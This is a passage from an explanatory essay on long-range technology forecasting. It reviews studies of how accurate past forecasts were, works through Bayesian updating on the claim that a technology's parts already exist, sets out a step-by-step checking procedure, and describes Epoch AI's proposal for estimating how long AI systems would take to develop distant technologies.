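*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reached a more optimistic conclusion. It collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of these forecasts on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, the system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. By looser measures, 81% of the forecasts were at least half true,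 and 89% pointed to a promising direction for research.

Most of the difference between 76% and 14% probably comes from differences in the question asked. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed by 2020, even if it had arrived many years earlier. Some forecasts were also easy. One, written in 1996, predicted a stealthy cruise missile, which the US Air Force already had in service. Others contradicted each other, with one writer expecting a laser on a combat aircraft by 2020 and another expecting none.

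Kott and Perconti acknowledge further limits. The assessors had to guess what vague forecasts meant. The researchers also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research goes well" became a plain prediction, which could make a careful forecaster look wrong. They did not count the technologies that appeared by 2020 without anyone predicting them.

Forecasts about information technology did better than others in all three studies. Kott and Perconti report average scores of 0.87 for technologies such as sensors and communications, and 0.65 for physical ones such as weapons and vehicles. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) looked at 100 predictions made in 1967 about the rest of the century. About 80% of those on computers and communications succeeded, and Albright suspects this was because steady trends in cost and capability were already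 visible. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Such forecasts can still fail, as the executives' promises about self-driving cars did.

In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy doubts that such studies can teach us much. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and researchers usually have no simple method to compare the forecasts with. Open Philanthropy funded Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which followed up the work of Fye and colleagues and aimed to check at least 400 long-term forecasts. Open Philanthropy then advised against drawing major conclusions from the results, partly because the study treated every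 forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. The success rates in the table are therefore too uncertain to use as a starting probability for a new technology.

### Updating on the claim

Bayes's theorem shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Here the evidence is that somebody says all the building blocks are there:

P(arrives, given the claim) = P(claim, if it arrives) × P(arrives) ÷ P(claim).

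Suppose that 20 out of 100 technologies will arrive within ten years, and that people make the parts claim for 16 of those 20 (80%) and 32 of the other 80 (40%). Of the 48 technologies for which people make the claim, 16 will arrive in that time, so the claim raises a technology's chance of arriving within ten years from 20% to 33%. If people instead make the claim for 56 of the other 80 (70%), then 16 of 72 will arrive in that time, and the chance rises only to 22%.

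These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often people make the claim about technologies that fail. The effect also depends on the starting chance:

| Starting chance | If people make the claim for 80% of arrivals and 40% of the rest | If people make it for 80% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 67% | 53% |

The right-hand column fits better when the speaker is raising money. A company that needs investors has a reason to say that its technology is close whether or not it is. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) tells forecasters to expect bias in data from sources that have a stake in how people interpret the data. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large construction projects may deliberately give optimistic estimates to win approval. Even honest founders will tend to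 be optimists, because people who doubt that a technology is close seldom start a company to build it. A company's admission that a part is missing therefore deserves more weight than its claim that all the parts exist.

The absence of the claim is also evidence. With the 80% and 40% figures, nobody makes the claim for 4 of the 20 technologies that arrive and 48 of the 80 that don't. So if nobody says the parts exist, the chance that the technology arrives falls from 20% to 4 ÷ 52, or about 8%.

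Hearing the claim from several sources adds little if they all rely on the same evidence. On the same figures, three independent claims would raise the chance from 20% to 67%. But if three companies are all relying on one laboratory result, the chance should stay close to 33%, the figure for a single claim.

A more specific claim can move the estimate much further. Suppose engineers report that all the parts have run together at full size for a week, and that such reports appear for 60% of the technologies that arrive within ten years but only 10% of those that don't. The report would raise the chance of arrival within ten years from 20% to 60%. A forecaster who hears only that the parts exist should therefore try to find out what people have made them do together.

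### A procedure for checking the claim

The following steps apply the evidence from earlier cases.

1. Define the target. Write down what the system must do, under what conditions, how reliably, at what price and by when. Two people who disagree about the forecast should be able to agree later on who was right.
2. List the parts before looking at what exists, because it is easy to leave out parts that nobody has. Include know-how, manufacturing equipment, infrastructure and any permission the system needs.
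3. Record the best performance each part has shown, and where. Then compare it with what the target needs. Alan Kay's notebook computer needed a screen with about 4,000 times as many points as the one that had inspired it.
4. Check the links. Find out which parts have to work together, and whether anyone has connected them. The integration readiness levels are a useful list of questions for this.
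5. Find the largest joint demonstration, meaning the one in which the most parts worked together in one machine at close to the required size. Records from separate machines don't count, since fusion's separate records multiply to far more than any one machine has achieved.
6. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability.
7. Adjust for effort and for the speed of trials.
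8. Name the next result that would change the estimate, and say by how much.

The choice of reference class is the easiest step to manipulate, since there is usually a past success or failure to support any view. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's method, in which the forecaster gathers similar projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and only then compares the new project with them. The National Research Council recommends Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong's stricter version for choosing analogies. At least five experts list every similar case they can think of, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to a possible outcome of the new project. The person running the exercise then turns their answers into a forecast using a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case.

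The reference class has to include failures, which Potter's list of inventions could not include. Suppose a forecaster finds 20 past projects that had reached the same stage, and 5 of them produced a product within ten years. The starting chance is 25%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. If all 20 projects already had their parts at the start of the ten years, the 25% already accounts for the parts being available. Raising it because somebody makes that claim would count the same evidence twice.

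Now suppose the new project can run twice as many trials a year as the old ones, and that progress depends only on the number of trials. Ten years of work is then worth twenty of theirs. If every project would succeed eventually, at a constant rate, the chance rises from 25% to

1 − 0.75² = 44%.

If only 40% of such projects can ever succeed, the 25% that arrived in ten years were 62.5% of those that could. Doubling the trials then raises the chance only to

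0.40 × (1 − 0.375²) = 34%.

Extra money and faster trials shorten the wait for a technology only if the project can succeed. They help less when some of the work, such as testing how long a part lasts, takes a fixed amount of time.

The method that removed the bias in the students' predictions would be useful here. The forecaster writes a plausible account of how this project could take as long as the typical case in the reference class. If that is difficult, the project may actually be different, or the forecaster may have thought only about the plan.

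The last step provides a check on the numbers. Suppose the current estimate is 25%, a full-size test is due next year with a 40% chance of success, and success would raise the estimate to 50%. The possible results have to average out to the current estimate, so

0.25 = 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × (estimate after failure),

which means that failure must lower it to about 8%. A forecaster who would still say 20% after a failed test has made a mistake somewhere. Either success should raise the estimate less, or the current estimate is too low.

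### Epoch AI's proposal

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes a related method for technologies that are much further away. It responds to forecasts, including one by Ajeya Cotra, that AI would probably develop spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two of taking over AI research. Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are. It wants some researchers to:

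1. choose a technology and define it precisely;
2. state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control;
3. estimate how long the AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

This method also begins by defining the target, but it relies more on calculation than on what people have already demonstrated, so it can be used when most of the parts don't exist and there is no good reference class. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach the speed needed for space travel, and that one burning gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. The writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio, television and telephone signals around the world through three satellites fixed above the equator, about 19 years before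 the first such satellite was launched.

Both men were right about what would work, but anyone who took their calculations to mean that the technology was close would have waited a long time. Epoch AI says its method is more about showing that a plausible engineering route exists, given enough resources, than predicting a date. It also admits that it picked these examples to support its case, and that a full record of similar attempts might look much worse.

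Epoch AI argues that researchers can reason about an AI far more intelligent than people by starting with a weaker one. This is its reply to the common objection that nobody can predict what the more intelligent AI would do. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could develop nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion more intelligent ones surely could too. The estimate for the human-level systems is therefore an upper limit on the time the more intelligent ones would need. It is less reliable as a lower limit, because a more intelligent AI might find a route that human-level experts would miss.

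Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such an analysis, Damon Binder's study of energy production. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in size within weeks. Binder assumes that the robots exist, so a forecaster would still have to estimate how long it will take to develop robots that can do the work.
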